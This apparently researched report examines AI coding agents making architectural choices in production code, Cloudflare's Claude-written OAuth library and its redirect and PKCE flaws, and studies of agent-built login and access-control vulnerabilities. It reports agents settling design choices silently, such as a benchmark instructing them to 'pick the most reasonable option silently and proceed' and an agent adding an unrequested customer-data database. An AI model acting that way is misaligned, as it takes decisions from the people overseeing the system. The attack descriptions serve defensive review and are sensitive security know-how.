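# Delegating architectural decisions to AI agents in production software, and what human oversight still has to do

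## How an agent comes to make an architectural decision

An AI coding agent is a program built around a language model that reads a codebase, edits files, runs commands and tests, and repeats these steps until it judges the task done. Developers use agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor on software that other people already depend on. Some tasks are small, such as fixing a bug or adding a button. Others change the design of a running system, such as splitting one large program into separate services or replacing the way users log in. Teams used to deliberate for days over changes like these, and they are still working out which parts of that process they can drop.

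The companies that build these agents now use them to write most of their code. Anthropic stated in the prospectus for its stock market listing, filed with the US securities regulator in October 2026, that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September. Engineers there spend more of their time directing and reviewing, according to Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. Anthropic does not define a contribution, as Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) pointed out, so it could be a line or a whole set of changes. The company also does not state how much of the code goes live without human edits.

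The firmer number is for production code, the code of the live system. As of May 2026, Claude wrote over 80% of what Anthropic merged into production, up from low single digits in February 2025, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The Decoder separates that share from a total above 90%, which also includes scripts and experimental code. Google puts its own share at 75%, but Thubron warns in *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written by AI* that companies count different things.

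### What makes a decision architectural

None of these percentages shows who chose the design. If a developer corrects a misspelt error message on a login page, nothing else in the system depends on the wording, and undoing the edit takes a minute. But every page, the mobile app and any partner software that connects to the system rely on how it recognises logged-in users. Undoing a change to that means changing all of them again, and probably logging everybody out.

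An architectural decision is a choice about a system's structure that other parts come to depend on and that is hard to reverse. In *ADR = Any Decision Record?*, the software architect Olaf Zimmermann (ZIO, 2021) starts from Grady Booch's phrase "a design decision that is costly to change" and adds seven quick tests of significance, including business risk, dependence on outside parties that the team cannot control, effects across the whole system, and a history of trouble. A new login method will usually meet all four of these criteria. Cognitect's *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (2011) counts a decision as significant if it affects structure, dependencies, interfaces, construction techniques or qualities such as speed and security.

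*Who Needs an Architect?* (Fowler, 2003) also relays a more social definition, in which architecture is the understanding of a design that a project's expert developers share, and a component matters because they say it does. This definition is hard to apply to a design that no expert discussed.

Under any of these definitions, the size of a change is a poor guide to whether it is architectural. A single changed line can determine whether a service checks a user's identity itself or trusts whichever program calls it.

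Login code makes a good running example because it involves few design choices, but those choices have wide consequences. Authentication establishes who a user or program is, and authorization decides what that user or program may do. Packt's *Why Authentication Is the Feature Most Developers Finish Without Finishing* treats these as separate questions, each with its own status code. A web server normally returns 401 for a missing identity and 403 for a missing permission.

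After a user logs in, the system needs a way to recognise their later requests. With server-side sessions, the server writes a record at login and gives the browser a long random identifier, normally in a cookie, which it looks up on each request. An administrator can shut out a stolen account by deleting the record. The drawback is that every part of the system that serves users has to reach the store of records.

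With signed tokens, the server gives the user a short, cryptographically signed text that contains the user's identity and an expiry time, usually as a JSON Web Token (JWT). Any service with the right key can check the signature without a lookup, which suits a system made of many services. But nobody can delete a token once a user has it, so unless the team builds a way to revoke it, the token works until it expires, even if it is stolen.

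### From prompt to production

Suppose an online shop stores its sessions on the server and has just moved billing into its own service. A developer gives an agent a one-line prompt, "Add login to the billing service."

A person still sets the intent by writing the prompt. But the one-line prompt leaves open whether billing reads the shop's session store or accepts signed tokens, which a careful team would already have settled in a ticket and a design discussion.

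Next the agent plans. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) describes how an agent starts each session with no memory of the project, so it searches the code and reads any instruction files the team has left for it. It finds the session code, sees that billing runs as a separate program, and picks tokens, which is the architectural decision. Whether a person hears of this decision before the code exists depends on how the agent is set up. The instructions printed in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) tell an agent to ask the user about unclear requirements, and give "which auth method" as an example. *VISTA* (2026), a benchmark for agents that build applications unattended, instead tells them to handle open choices this way: "pick the most reasonable option silently and proceed".

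The agent then changes several files, runs the tests, repairs what fails and tries again. *From Code-Centric to Intent-Centric Software Engineering* (2026) treats this cycle as the break with earlier tools that only completed code. If the tests pass, the team knows that the tokens work the way the agent designed them, but such tests cannot show whether billing should accept tokens at all.

Then the agent opens a pull request, a proposed set of changes that joins the main codebase only after review. Traditionally another engineer reviews it, and someone with authority over the code approves it. Many companies also require a sign-off, a named person's recorded approval, before the change is deployed to users. If the change stops customers from paying, the people who approved it and the team that runs the service are accountable.

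A team can keep all those human steps and still miss the choice of tokens, because the agent makes that choice after the developer has stated the intent, and the reviewer first sees it in finished, working code.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) gives the best available measurement of how often this happens. Anthropic had a model read about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, list the meaningful decisions in each, and attribute every one to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as done) and about 20% of the execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write, which commands to run). Claude made the rest.

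That summary is too simple for architecture, because many architectural decisions are about how to build something. Anthropic's classifier treats the choice of programming language as execution, while ZIO cites it as a textbook architectural decision. The 30% of planning decisions that Claude made include choices of approach, and the choice between sessions and tokens would be one of these. The agent took about ten actions per prompt on average, and about sixteen in sessions where Claude did most of the planning. The study excludes non-interactive runs, which Anthropic calls a substantial share of activity and in which the agent has nobody to ask.

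Practitioners describe the same thing. In July 2026, van Heesch, Zimmermann and Kohls ran a discussion among 22 practitioners and researchers, reported in *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (2026). One participant had asked Claude whether a component should become its own service. Claude agreed and, "after a few back and forth", carried out the split. Another participant now writes a detailed plan first instead of giving one-line prompts, because the agent fills the gaps with assumptions the participant does not share. The expert in *Cheap Code, Costly Judgment* (2026) worked similarly, reading little of the agents' code and supervising through the design, the requirements and the validation. Both habits move human effort earlier in the process, but people may come to understand the code less well.

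### Five ways a design gets chosen without a decision

In *Architecture Without Architects*, Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) surveyed six coding tools and identified five mechanisms by which agents make architectural choices that nobody reviews as architectural choices. It is a position paper, and its support is stronger for some mechanisms than for others, but later measurements are relevant to several of them.

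The first step is choosing a model, and this choice can change the design because different models write structurally different code. *What Fable Actually Chooses* (2026) compares several generations of Claude on the same prompts. It was published by Amplifying, a firm that tests which tools agents pick and sells private benchmarks to tool makers. When asked to add caching (keeping recent results at hand to save work), Claude Sonnet 4.5 never wrote its own cache, while Claude Fable 5, from mid-2026, did so in 57% of its picks. In one pair of answers, the older model proposed Redis, a separate storage service that many machines can share, while the newer one kept the cache inside a single process and left a note on how to swap Redis in later. A team that upgraded its model between those two requests would have got a different system from the same prompt.

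Task decomposition is how the agent divides its work. Claude Code can hand individual files to sub-agents, and Cursor can run several agents at once on separate copies of the code. Konrad and colleagues argue that whoever divides the work sets the boundaries between modules. They don't measure this, but login code is an easy example. If one sub-agent writes the customer pages and another writes the administrator pages, each may write its own identity check.

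The third mechanism, default configuration, has the most direct evidence. Developers can write rules for agents, but without them an agent falls back on habits from its training data. Ong and Vikati (2026), in *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, sent Claude Code 2,430 requests that named no tool, such as "add user authentication". In the Python starter project, every identifiable login choice was a hand-built signed-token scheme. In the project built on Next.js, a JavaScript framework, 91% used an existing library, NextAuth.js. The kind of project therefore largely determined whether the login code was hand-built. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025) also found that agents' library choices followed the norms of each language.

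Writing rules down helps less than one would hope, because the existing code may already break them. Ghimire and Damian checked 184 dependency rules from agents' instruction files, such as a ban on browser code importing server code, against the projects they governed. The code already broke 33 of the rules (18%) on the day they were written, and nearly all of those stayed broken. An agent working in such a project has a rule that conflicts with the example code around it.

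Scaffolding generates a whole project skeleton at once. A template fixes the framework, database, login method and deployment target, so the person who wrote the template made the architectural choice, perhaps years ago. An agent that generates a complete project from one prompt settles all those choices in a single exchange. Agents sometimes stop to ask. Ong and Vikati could not identify a chosen tool in 357 responses, and in 38% of those Claude Code had asked a clarifying question.

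The last mechanism is the way an agent connects to outside services. Some tools use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard by which models find and call other software, and the systems they produce use it too. Older tools write service access directly into the code, which ties the system to the platform that generated it. Either way, the tool has picked the integration design. A case in Amplifying's tests suggests that what an agent can access also affects the design. Fable 5 wrote its own login code for a browser application because Supabase, the outside service it would otherwise have used, needed an account and keys that only a person could create, though signing up would have taken a few minutes. The login code ran in the user's browser, which may be enough for a prototype but cannot protect data on a server, because the user controls the browser.

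What these choices have in common, for Konrad and colleagues, is that they arrive bundled together, within seconds, and with no recorded reasons.

### One chatbot, three prompts

Konrad and colleagues had Claude Code build a customer-service chatbot three times, with default settings and no shared context. All three versions used the same web framework and called the same language model when running, but the prompts differed.

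| What the prompt asked for | What the agent added | Lines of code | Files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer product questions from a FAQ | FAQ loader, chat handler | 141 | 2 |
| Return structured data (intent, confidence, entities) and validate it | Validation schema, retry handler, fallback | 472 | 4 |
| Act as an agent that can search a knowledge base, fetch an account and escalate to a human | Tool registry, agent loop, SQLite database | 827 | 6 |

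The paper offers this as "illustration, not experimental proof", and the caution is warranted because the comparison used one tool and ran each prompt once. The abstract attributes the differences to wording alone, for the same task, which goes too far because the longer prompts ask for more. A chatbot that can look up accounts needs more code than one that reads out a FAQ, whoever writes it. The database is more telling. As the paper summarises it, the third prompt names three capabilities and no storage, but the agent added a SQLite store to keep state. Somebody now has to back up that store, secure it and decide how long it keeps customers' data.

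Agents are more consistent than the demonstration suggests when only the phrasing of a request changes. Ong and Vikati worded each request in five ways and found that the tool choice was stable 76% of the time on average. The type of project mattered more than the phrasing.

Sagenschneider (2026), in *Conserved amount, negotiable placement*, ran the experiment at scale. An agent made sixty successive changes to the business rules behind one web endpoint, ten times under each of five conditions, which ranged from a bare request to a second agent reviewing each change. It did this in two versions of the application, for 6,000 changes in total. One version used Spring, a common Java framework, in the ordinary style where each new rule goes into existing code. The other used OfficeFloor, where each rule becomes a separate function. The comparison between the two needs some caution because OfficeFloor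 is Sagenschneider's own framework.

The instructions barely affected the total complexity of the finished code, which varied by 7% to 20% across all conditions and both versions, depending on the measure. Since the amount of logic stays roughly constant when the requirements are fixed, most of the sixfold growth in the chatbot demonstration probably came from the extra features. The instructions did affect where the logic went. In the Spring version, a bare request led to 34% of all changes landing in a single file, but the share fell to 12% when the prompt disclosed the formula that scored the code's structure. In the OfficeFloor version, the share was 11% without any added guidance. The other prompts and automated checks hardly changed it, while the reviewing agent raised it to 15%.

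The test covered business rules, and nobody has repeated it on login code. If the pattern carries over, a team's prompts and existing code structure will have little effect on how much authentication code an agent writes but a large effect on where it puts the identity check. The agent could write one check that every request passes through, or a copy in each handler, which a later change could leave out.

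## Cloudflare's login library: written by Claude, reviewed line by line by experts

In the billing example, the reviewer first sees the choice of tokens in finished code. Cloudflare, which delivers websites and runs customers' programs on a worldwide network, has published a case where an expert chose the design before the model wrote anything. In March 2025 Kenton Varda, the lead engineer of Workers, the service that runs those programs, began building a login library with Claude. Cloudflare released the code with many of Varda's prompts in the commit history, the log of each change and its message.

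The library implements the provider side of OAuth, a standard that lets users give a program limited access to their account on another service without sharing their password. According to Cloudflare's *AGENTS.md*, the repository's instruction file for coding agents, the library's main purpose is to protect servers that offer tools to AI models through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A mistake in the library can affect every application that uses it.

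Cloudflare (2025) states in the README, the library's front page, that Claude wrote most of the code and that security experts reviewed every line and checked it against the relevant RFCs, the documents that define internet standards. Varda rejects the label "vibe coded", slang for accepting a model's code without really reading it. He writes that he started the project "fully expecting the AI to produce terrible code for me to laugh at" and was shocked when it looked pretty good.

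In a comment that Willison (2025) reposted, Varda estimated that the library took a few days with AI and would have taken weeks, perhaps months, by hand. He called the project close to an ideal case for AI because the standard, the platform and the specification were all clear, and said AI had saved him little time on the Workers system itself. In a Hacker News reply to srhtftw, he counted about five days of heavy work, all his own, and described the other main contributor's changes as minor.

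### What Varda designed and what Claude filled in

Posting as kentonv, Varda said he gave Claude an unusual programming interface, storage layout and encryption scheme, and that Claude understood and implemented all of them. The interface is the kind of architectural decision that the billing example left to the agent. The library wraps a developer's whole program, so requests for protected data reach the library first. It checks the token before calling the developer's code with the user's details attached. Handlers don't need their own identity checks, so a developer can't forget to add one in a later change.

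The encryption prompts show most clearly who decided what. An application can attach private data to each login, such as a username or a key to another service. The library calls this data props. Varda wanted only the holder of a valid token to be able to read the props, but a login has several valid tokens over its life, and encrypting the data again for each would be wasteful. So Varda instructed Claude to encrypt the props once with one key, then store a separately encrypted copy of that key for each token.

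The prompts reprinted in *Reviewing Cloudflare's AI coded Workers OAuth Provider* show that Claude's first version had a serious security flaw. Claude encrypted each copy using the token's SHA-256 hash, a fixed-length fingerprint that nobody can turn back into the token. But the library already used that hash as the token's ID and stored it next to the encrypted copy, so anybody who could read the storage could decrypt every copy.

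Varda saw this and told Claude to compute the two values differently. Claude switched to PBKDF2 with 100,000 rounds, a deliberately slow function that protects passwords against guessing. Tokens are long and random, so nobody can guess them, and the slow function would only have wasted computing time. Varda then asked for HMAC, a hash that takes a key as a second input. Claude's first version used H(t), the SHA-256 hash of the token t, for both the ID and the lock. The final version keeps H(t) as the ID but uses HMAC(c, t) for the lock, where c is a fixed number in the source code, so knowing the ID no longer helps anyone compute the lock.

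In another commit, Varda noticed that Claude was also saving an unencrypted "backup" of the encryption key in the login's own record, which defeated the whole scheme. On a different bug, Claude kept doing the wrong thing after several requests, so Varda wrote the fix by hand, according to the commit message that infinitebattery quoted on Hacker News. Other features went more smoothly, but duncan.dev's *Cloudflare’s OAuth provider written by Claude*, which also reviewed the history, found that almost every feature needed some iteration.

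In Anthropic's study of Claude Code sessions, choosing the input for a lock would probably count as an execution decision, the kind Claude usually makes. Here one such choice undid a planning decision that Varda had made carefully, and it took someone who understood both the scheme and the cryptography to notice.

Varda also documented at least one of his own unorthodox choices. Programs use refresh tokens to get new access tokens without asking the user to log in again. The OAuth 2.1 draft requires each refresh token to work only once, unless the server ties it cryptographically to the program. In the README, Cloudflare objects that a program could lose its connection before saving the replacement and lock itself out for good. The library therefore keeps the previous refresh token valid until the program uses the new one. Readers who disagree can still find the reason for this choice, whereas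 the database that the chatbot added unasked came with no explanation.

### How OAuth hands over access

Suppose a user wants an AI assistant to read files held by a document service, and the document service uses Cloudflare's library.

1. The assistant's developer registers it with the document service. The service issues a client ID and records the assistant's redirect addresses, the web addresses to which it may send users back.
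2. The assistant sends the user's browser to the document service's authorization page. The link contains the client ID, the access that the assistant wants and the redirect address for this login.
3. The document service establishes who the user is and asks whether the assistant may have this access.
4. If the user agrees, the service sends the browser to the redirect address with a short-lived authorization code attached.
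5. The assistant sends the code to the service's token endpoint, a separate address for this purpose, and receives an access token. In Cloudflare's library the token lasts one hour by default.
6. The assistant attaches the token to each request for files, and the library checks it.

The library performs the exchange in step 5 and the check in step 6. It provides helper functions for the earlier steps, but the document service's developers write the authorization page and decide when to ask for consent.

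The login uses an intermediate code for safety. The code passes through the user's browser, where someone may intercept it, so it should work only for the program that began the login. Willison's *OAuth from First Principles* quotes a similar explanation. Cloudflare's two published flaws both weakened this protection.

### An address that nobody had registered

One invariant in step 4, meaning a property that must always hold, is that the service sends codes only to addresses the program registered. OAuth 2.1 requires the address in the request to match a registered one character for character, according to WorkOS's comparison of OAuth 2.0 and 2.1.

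*CVE-2025-4143* (2025), Cloudflare's entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, explains that an OAuth server should check the address against the registered list twice, when the login begins and again when the program exchanges the code. Cloudflare's library skipped the first check, which is much more important, and so accepted any address when the login began.

An attacker could exploit this gap if the user has already approved the assistant. The attacker lures the user to a malicious page, which sends the browser to the document service with the assistant's client ID and the attacker's own redirect address. If the service skips the consent question for programs the user has approved before, as many do, it sends a new code to the attacker. The check at the exchange comes too late, because the attacker already has the code and can presumably put a registered address in the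 exchange request. The attacker can then use the resulting token to act as the user.

Cloudflare rated the flaw's severity 6.0 out of 10, or medium, because an attack works only if the user visits the malicious page and the application automatically approves returning programs.

The fault was a missing check, which line-by-line review is poorly suited to finding. Miggo's *CVE-2025-4143* places the gap in the function that reads the details of an incoming login request. Every line of such a function can be correct even if the function never checks the redirect address it returns. A reviewer who searched the same file for a redirect check would also have found one, in the code for the token exchange. The automatic approval that made the gap dangerous was outside the library, in applications that Cloudflare's reviewers weren't reading.

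Varda added a note to the advisory saying that he was well aware of the rule, had thought about it a lot during the design, and then somehow forgot to make sure the check was in the code. Knowing the rule so well may have made the missing check harder to notice, since readers tend to fill in what they expect to find.

The fix came with a test that sends an unregistered address and checks that the library refuses it. Anyone with a copy of the standard could have written this test before Claude wrote any code.

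### A check that attackers could switch off

PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange) stops a thief from using a code stolen on its way through the browser. Before step 2, the assistant generates a random secret, the verifier, for this one login. It sends only the verifier's hash, the challenge, with the login request. In step 5 it sends the verifier itself along with the code. The service hashes the verifier and issues a token only if the result equals the challenge. A thief who has the code, and even the challenge, still can't work out the verifier.

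This ties the end of a login to whoever began it. It doesn't protect against the redirect attack, because the attacker begins that login and can choose the secret.

Cloudflare's library contained the PKCE check, but an attacker could make the library skip it, according to Cloudflare's *CVE-2025-4144* (2025). Cloudflare calls this a downgrade attack, which forces a system into an older, weaker way of working, but doesn't describe the steps. In the usual PKCE downgrade attack, the attacker removes the challenge from the login request. Because PKCE was optional in OAuth 2.0, a server may treat a request without a challenge as an old-style login and issue a code that needs no verifier. The assistant still sends its verifier in step 5, but the server has nothing to compare it with and ignores it.

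The library failed to ensure that a login the program began with PKCE could never finish without it. Correct comparison code isn't enough to guarantee this, because the condition that decides whether the comparison runs must also be right. If the library's fault took the usual form, a reviewer would have read something like "if there is a challenge, check the verifier", which looks sensible. The two obvious tests would also have passed, since the library would accept a correct verifier and reject a wrong one. To find the fault, a reviewer would have to ask what an attacker gains by leaving the challenge out, then trace the missing value from one web request into storage and on to the later request that reads it.

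Cloudflare rated the PKCE flaw 5.3 (medium) and describes PKCE as an extra layer of defence. OpenCVE (2025) lists a second score of 9.8 (critical), dated eleven days later. That score assumes an attacker needs nothing from the victim and gains full control, which is hard to reconcile with a safeguard that matters only if an attacker can also steal or plant an authorization code. Cloudflare's score seems more accurate, though the company was rating its own software.

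Cloudflare fixed both flaws in version 0.0.5. The redirect flaw had no workaround, according to OSV's *GHSA-4pc9-x2fx-p7vj* (2025), so every affected application had to upgrade. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation of either flaw when Cloudflare published them on 1 May 2025.

Cloudflare still described the library as "very new, prerelease software" in the version 0.0.5 README on the package's download page. Prospective users had that warning as well as the promise of line-by-line review.

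### An OAuth specialist reads the code

In June 2025 Neil Madden published an independent review on his blog, *A look at Cloudflare's AI-coded OAuth library*. Madden has written a book on API security and helped build the OAuth product of ForgeRock, which sells login software. He said he had only taken a brief look. Cloudflare had already fixed the redirect and PKCE flaws.

He was fairly impressed at first. The code was well structured for a single file, and he liked most of the encryption design, which he credited to the engineers and thought Claude had implemented well. He also pointed out how much Varda needed to know to catch the reused hash and question the switch to PBKDF2.

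Madden's most important criticism was that the tests covered only basic functions. He considers it a bare minimum for login software to test every MUST and MUST NOT rule in the standard, along with as many kinds of abuse as the team can think of. Both flaws that Cloudflare had just fixed were failures to enforce such rules.

He also found that the library offered the implicit grant, an OAuth 2.0 flow that sends the access token directly through the browser, without a code exchange. OAuth 2.1 removes this flow. From the commit message, Madden inferred that the engineers had asked Claude how to support programs that cannot store a secret securely and taken its suggestion. PKCE already solves that problem. A setting was supposed to turn the implicit grant off, but the code checked it only in an optional helper function, not when issuing tokens. To Madden, this suggested that the people involved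 were unfamiliar with the OAuth standards, which is hard to reconcile with the README and Varda's note in the advisory.

Madden also found bias in the random strings the library used for token IDs, apparently present since Claude's first commit. In the common form of this bug, a program turns a random byte, which has 256 possible values, into one of 62 letters and digits by taking the remainder after dividing by 62. Because 62 doesn't divide evenly into 256, eight of the characters come up five times in 256 and the rest four times. This loses less than a hundredth of a bit of randomness per character, and Madden didn't think anyone could exploit the bias in Cloudflare's library. But he took it as evidence that experts hadn't really reviewed every line, or had trusted Claude too much.

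Claude wasn't responsible for everything Madden disliked. The library let scripts on any website call it and read the replies, which he thought looked suspicious but was probably harmless here. According to the commit log, people had chosen this.

The dispute over one constant shows that experts don't always agree on what counts as a flaw. Ory's *Cloudflare, please don't vibe code your own crypto*, by the founder of a company that sells competing OAuth software, objects to the fixed number c in the lock formula because anybody can read it in the public source code, so an attacker with a stolen token could decrypt that user's props. Madden considers the constant fine because it only has to make the lock differ from the ID. Madden's argument is stronger, since the attacker would also need the encrypted data from Cloudflare's storage, and Cloudflare promises in the README only that the storage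 reveals little by itself. Ory is right, though, that a secret constant would have added another obstacle.

Madden's review also raises doubt about how Cloudflare checked the code. Madden counted 21 commits made directly to the main codebase on the first day, all by one developer, and saw no sign of a separate review. Varda has described reading Claude's output as it appeared and asking for changes immediately. Both accounts can be true if the person checking most of the lines was also the person writing the prompts. An expert can check every line that way, but there is no second reader who doesn't already know what the code is meant to do.

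### The library since

Cloudflare has kept developing the library, which had reached version 0.7.0 by May 2026. Since June 2025, the source file has grown from about 2,600 lines to about 4,100, and the tests from about 2,200 to about 6,400. The code is still in one file, which Cloudflare now says is a deliberate choice to make auditing easier. A comment on a pull request can trigger an AI review, and the automated tests must pass before any change is merged.

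The instruction file also requires agents to ask before they change the storage layout, modify an OAuth endpoint or flow, add a feature setting or bring in outside code. Varda made most of these decisions himself in 2025, and the rule now leaves them to whoever prompts the next agent.

Some early choices have proved hard to reverse. PKCE has a weaker "plain" method in which the challenge is the verifier itself, so anyone who sees the login request knows the secret. As of March 2026, the library still accepted this method by default for backward compatibility, and developers who want only the hashed method have to turn the plain one off. The implicit grant also remains available but is off by default.

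stack.watch's *CloudFlare Workers Oauth Provider* lists two published vulnerabilities for 2025 and none for 2026 as of June. The newest entries in GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Cloudflare/Workers-Oauth-Provider package* are also from 2025. This is mildly reassuring, since specialists and competitors have both gone looking for faults in the code, though an empty list can also mean that people stopped looking.

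In November 2025 Cloudflare disclosed that its MCP demo applications didn't properly check the redirect address when a user returned from a login (whoiskatrin, 2025, *Missing validation of redirect_uri on OAuth callback handler*). Its engineers already had a recent, public example of the same kind of mistake in the company's own login library.

### What the missing comparison leaves open

Expert review of the AI-written code caught some serious flaws and missed others. Varda caught a reused hash and an unlocked backup key, either of which would have ruined the encryption, and a less expert reviewer would probably have missed both. In those cases, the faulty code was on the screen and contradicted a design he had just specified. He missed that one check was absent and, apparently, that a condition let an attacker avoid another. In both missed cases, the rule was in an outside standard, so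 a team could have turned it into a test.

Nobody built a comparable version without AI, so it's unknown whether people writing the library by hand would have avoided these errors. OAuth is hard to get right. Madden recalled hundreds of security bugs in ForgeRock's OAuth implementation, despite careful expert review and hundreds of thousands of automated tests on every change. He added in the discussion of his review that those tests predated language models and that the product did much more than OAuth, so the count isn't a fair baseline for a small library.

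Other login libraries have had basic gaps too. Snyk reported that every version up to 15.0.1 of fastapi-users, a Python library with 12 million downloads a month, did not check that a login was completed in the same browser that started it. In some applications, an attacker could take over an account after one click by the victim.

Counting known flaws wouldn't settle the comparison either, because people looked unusually hard for mistakes in Cloudflare's login library after the company announced that Claude had written it. An ordinary handwritten library seldom gets that much scrutiny in its first three months. Researchers can at least count flaws under equal scrutiny by giving many agents the same login task.

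Madden concluded that for something as important as login he would rather write the code himself, to be sure he had thought it through. That is reasonable advice, and writing the code by hand might have reminded Varda of the redirect rule. But Varda had already thought about the rule at length, so thinking it through was not enough.

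## Tests of agents on login and access control

In March 2026, DryRun Security, a company that sells automated code review, gave Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini the same specifications for two applications. Each agent built them feature by feature through pull requests. According to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes*, one was a web app for tracking children's allergies and family contacts, and the other was a browser racing game with player accounts, high scores and multiplayer races. DryRun added no security guidance to the prompts.

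Of the 30 pull requests, 26 contained at least one vulnerability. DryRun counted 143 issues across 38 scans, 30 of individual pull requests and eight of the whole code before or after the work, so a flaw that stayed in the code may be counted several times. The six finished applications contained 53 issues altogether, and the web app's starting code had nine before the agents began work.

DryRun found the issues with its own product, and nobody built the same applications by hand for comparison. Codex finished with the fewest issues in both applications, but each agent built each one only once, which is too little to rank the agents. The starting project may matter more than the agent. Ong and Vikati (2026), in *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, had both agents build a web app with login and admin controls in two different starter projects, then ran 33 exploit tests on the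 results. The scores varied mostly with the framework.

DryRun tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all since replaced by newer models, so its 87% rate is weak evidence about current agents. The kinds of mistake are more informative, because models from three companies made the same ones. In the game, all three agents let the player's browser report scores and balances without checking them on the server. They also left a fallback secret for signing login tokens in the code, so anyone who read it could forge a token. In the web app, every "log in with another account" feature lacked the random value that ties the end of a login to the browser that began it. Snyk found the same gap in fastapi-users.

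Most of the serious flaws in the finished games came from design choices in a single pull request, which added player login and saved games.

### A correct check that nothing calls

The most instructive failure involved the game's live connection. Normally, a browser sends a request and the server responds once. A multiplayer game needs messages to flow steadily both ways, so it uses a WebSocket, a connection that stays open. The browser starts one by sending the server a request to "upgrade" the connection.

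All three agents wrote a correct identity check for ordinary requests. They wrote it as middleware, code that the server runs before the function that answers a request. But none of them attached the check to the code that handles upgrades to a live connection, so in every finished version of the game, anyone could open one without logging in.

This mistake is easy to make because many web servers handle WebSocket upgrade requests differently from ordinary requests. A request for a saved game passes through the list of middleware, where the check rejects it if the token is missing. An upgrade request often skips the middleware and goes straight to the WebSocket code, so the server never reads the token unless a developer calls the check there too.

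As with Cloudflare's missing redirect check, a reviewer could read every line and find nothing wrong, but here the fault is in how the files work together. The middleware is correct, and so is the code that attaches it to ordinary requests. The file that handles game messages looks reasonable if the reader assumes, as the agent presumably did, that other code has already checked the player. A reviewer who reads only the changed lines is even less likely to notice the gap if one pull request adds login and another adds the live connection.

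The server must never serve anyone it hasn't identified. This has to hold across the whole program, so a reviewer must list every way in and confirm that each one leads to an identity check. A test can then cover each entrance, for example by opening a WebSocket without a token and expecting a refusal. Such a test is short, but somebody has to realise that the WebSocket is an entrance. Varda had the Cloudflare library wrap a developer's whole program to guard against this sort of omission.

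The agents made the same mistake with rate limiting, which caps how often someone can attempt an action such as guessing a password. Every codebase contained the code for it, but no agent connected it to the application. TechIntelPro lists missing protection against password guessing among four authentication weaknesses that DryRun found in every finished codebase. DryRun points out that scanners that search for known bad patterns miss such flaws. The company sells an alternative to those scanners, but its point is sound, because a pattern search can't match missing code.

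Even when repairing a known access flaw, agents can add a check that the code never calls. *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026) describes a patch for Memos, a note-taking program, in which the model DeepSeek-V4 Pro added a validation function but did not call it from the vulnerable handler. In a patch for OpenEMR, a medical records system, the same model put the right check on the right page but failed to remove the permission from the front-office and accounting groups, so the check still let them in. The model could see only part of OpenEMR's code, which made this mistake hard to avoid.

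The OpenEMR case is a failure of authorization, and such failures are harder to find than a missing login check. *ABSENTIA* (2026) gives the example of a page that requires a login but shows any logged-in user anybody's invoice. A language model can often infer the intended permissions from the code, but it searches for violations haphazardly. The paper's tool, also called ABSENTIA, therefore has agents first map each of the application's addresses to the code behind it, which gives them a list of addresses to check.

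### Access control in deployed applications

The same faults turn up in software that people use. Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, collected 9,041 open-source applications with at least 90% of both commits and lines written by AI. They audited 200 chosen at random from those live on the public internet. Four AI audits of each application produced 11,150 raw reports. After duplicates were removed and the rest tested, two of the researchers examined each remaining flaw and kept it only if both judged it exploitable.

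The audit confirmed 1,186 vulnerabilities, and 91% of the applications had at least one. Broken access control, which covers missing or incomplete permission checks, affected 64% of the applications, and authentication failures affected 51.5%. Two outside security researchers reviewed 20 applications without seeing the results and found no vulnerabilities that the audit had missed.

These are mostly quick projects, with a median of about eight days between the first and last commit. Deng and colleagues had no comparison group of handwritten applications. Their figures are best read as describing what agents produce when people check little of the work.

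In one of Deng and colleagues' cases, which resembles the WebSocket failure, an agent added a key check to a new group of addresses but left 11 older handlers open. They traced 110 flaws (9.3%) to an agent that applied a protection in one place but not in others. In another application, the login route contained a note to add password verification later, but nobody added it, so anyone could log in with just an email address. The largest group, 658 flaws (55.5%), broke security rules that the user had never stated, such as enforcing permissions on the server.

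Deng and colleagues then rebuilt the situations in which agents had introduced 70 of these flaws and asked newer agents to build the same features. They ran each situation three times under eight conditions, changing one thing at a time from a baseline that used a short, non-expert prompt and GPT-5.6 Terra, OpenAI's mid-sized model.

| Condition | Runs in which the flaw returned |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 25.7% |
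| Prompt asks for code "ready for production" | 11.0% |
| Agent has a set of security instructions | 11.9% |
| Prompt asks for well-structured code | 22.9% |
| Prompt asks the agent to review its changes | 23.8% |
| Stronger model (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 26.2% |
| Weaker model (GPT-5.6 Luna) | 39.5% |
| Detailed technical prompt | 45.7% |

The last row matters for anyone who supervises agents by writing detailed plans, as some practitioners in van Heesch's discussion do. Deng and colleagues noticed that the agent followed a detailed prompt more literally and used less of its own judgment about security. A plan that specifies the data format and page layout but not who may open the page can apparently lead to worse results than a short request. In this experiment, adding to the prompt that the code should be ready for production cut the rate by more than half.

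In 22% of the combinations of flaw and condition, three identical attempts produced a mix of safe and unsafe code, so one safe result doesn't show that an agent consistently handles a task safely.

### Copying the flaws already in the code

Deng and colleagues studied applications that agents built from scratch, but most production work changes existing code. Ghimire and Damian found that projects often break their own written rules, which leaves agents with bad examples to follow. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) measured how much such examples affect security by giving agents identical tasks and changing only the security of the surrounding code.

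Their first set had 96 tasks, made from 24 specifications in four programming frameworks. In each task, the agent had to build a new backend application. In one version of the project, neighbouring folders held unrelated, secure applications. In another, those applications had known flaws, and a third version had no other applications. The researchers then attacked the agent's application, for example by sending it malicious database commands or checking whether it stored passwords in readable form.

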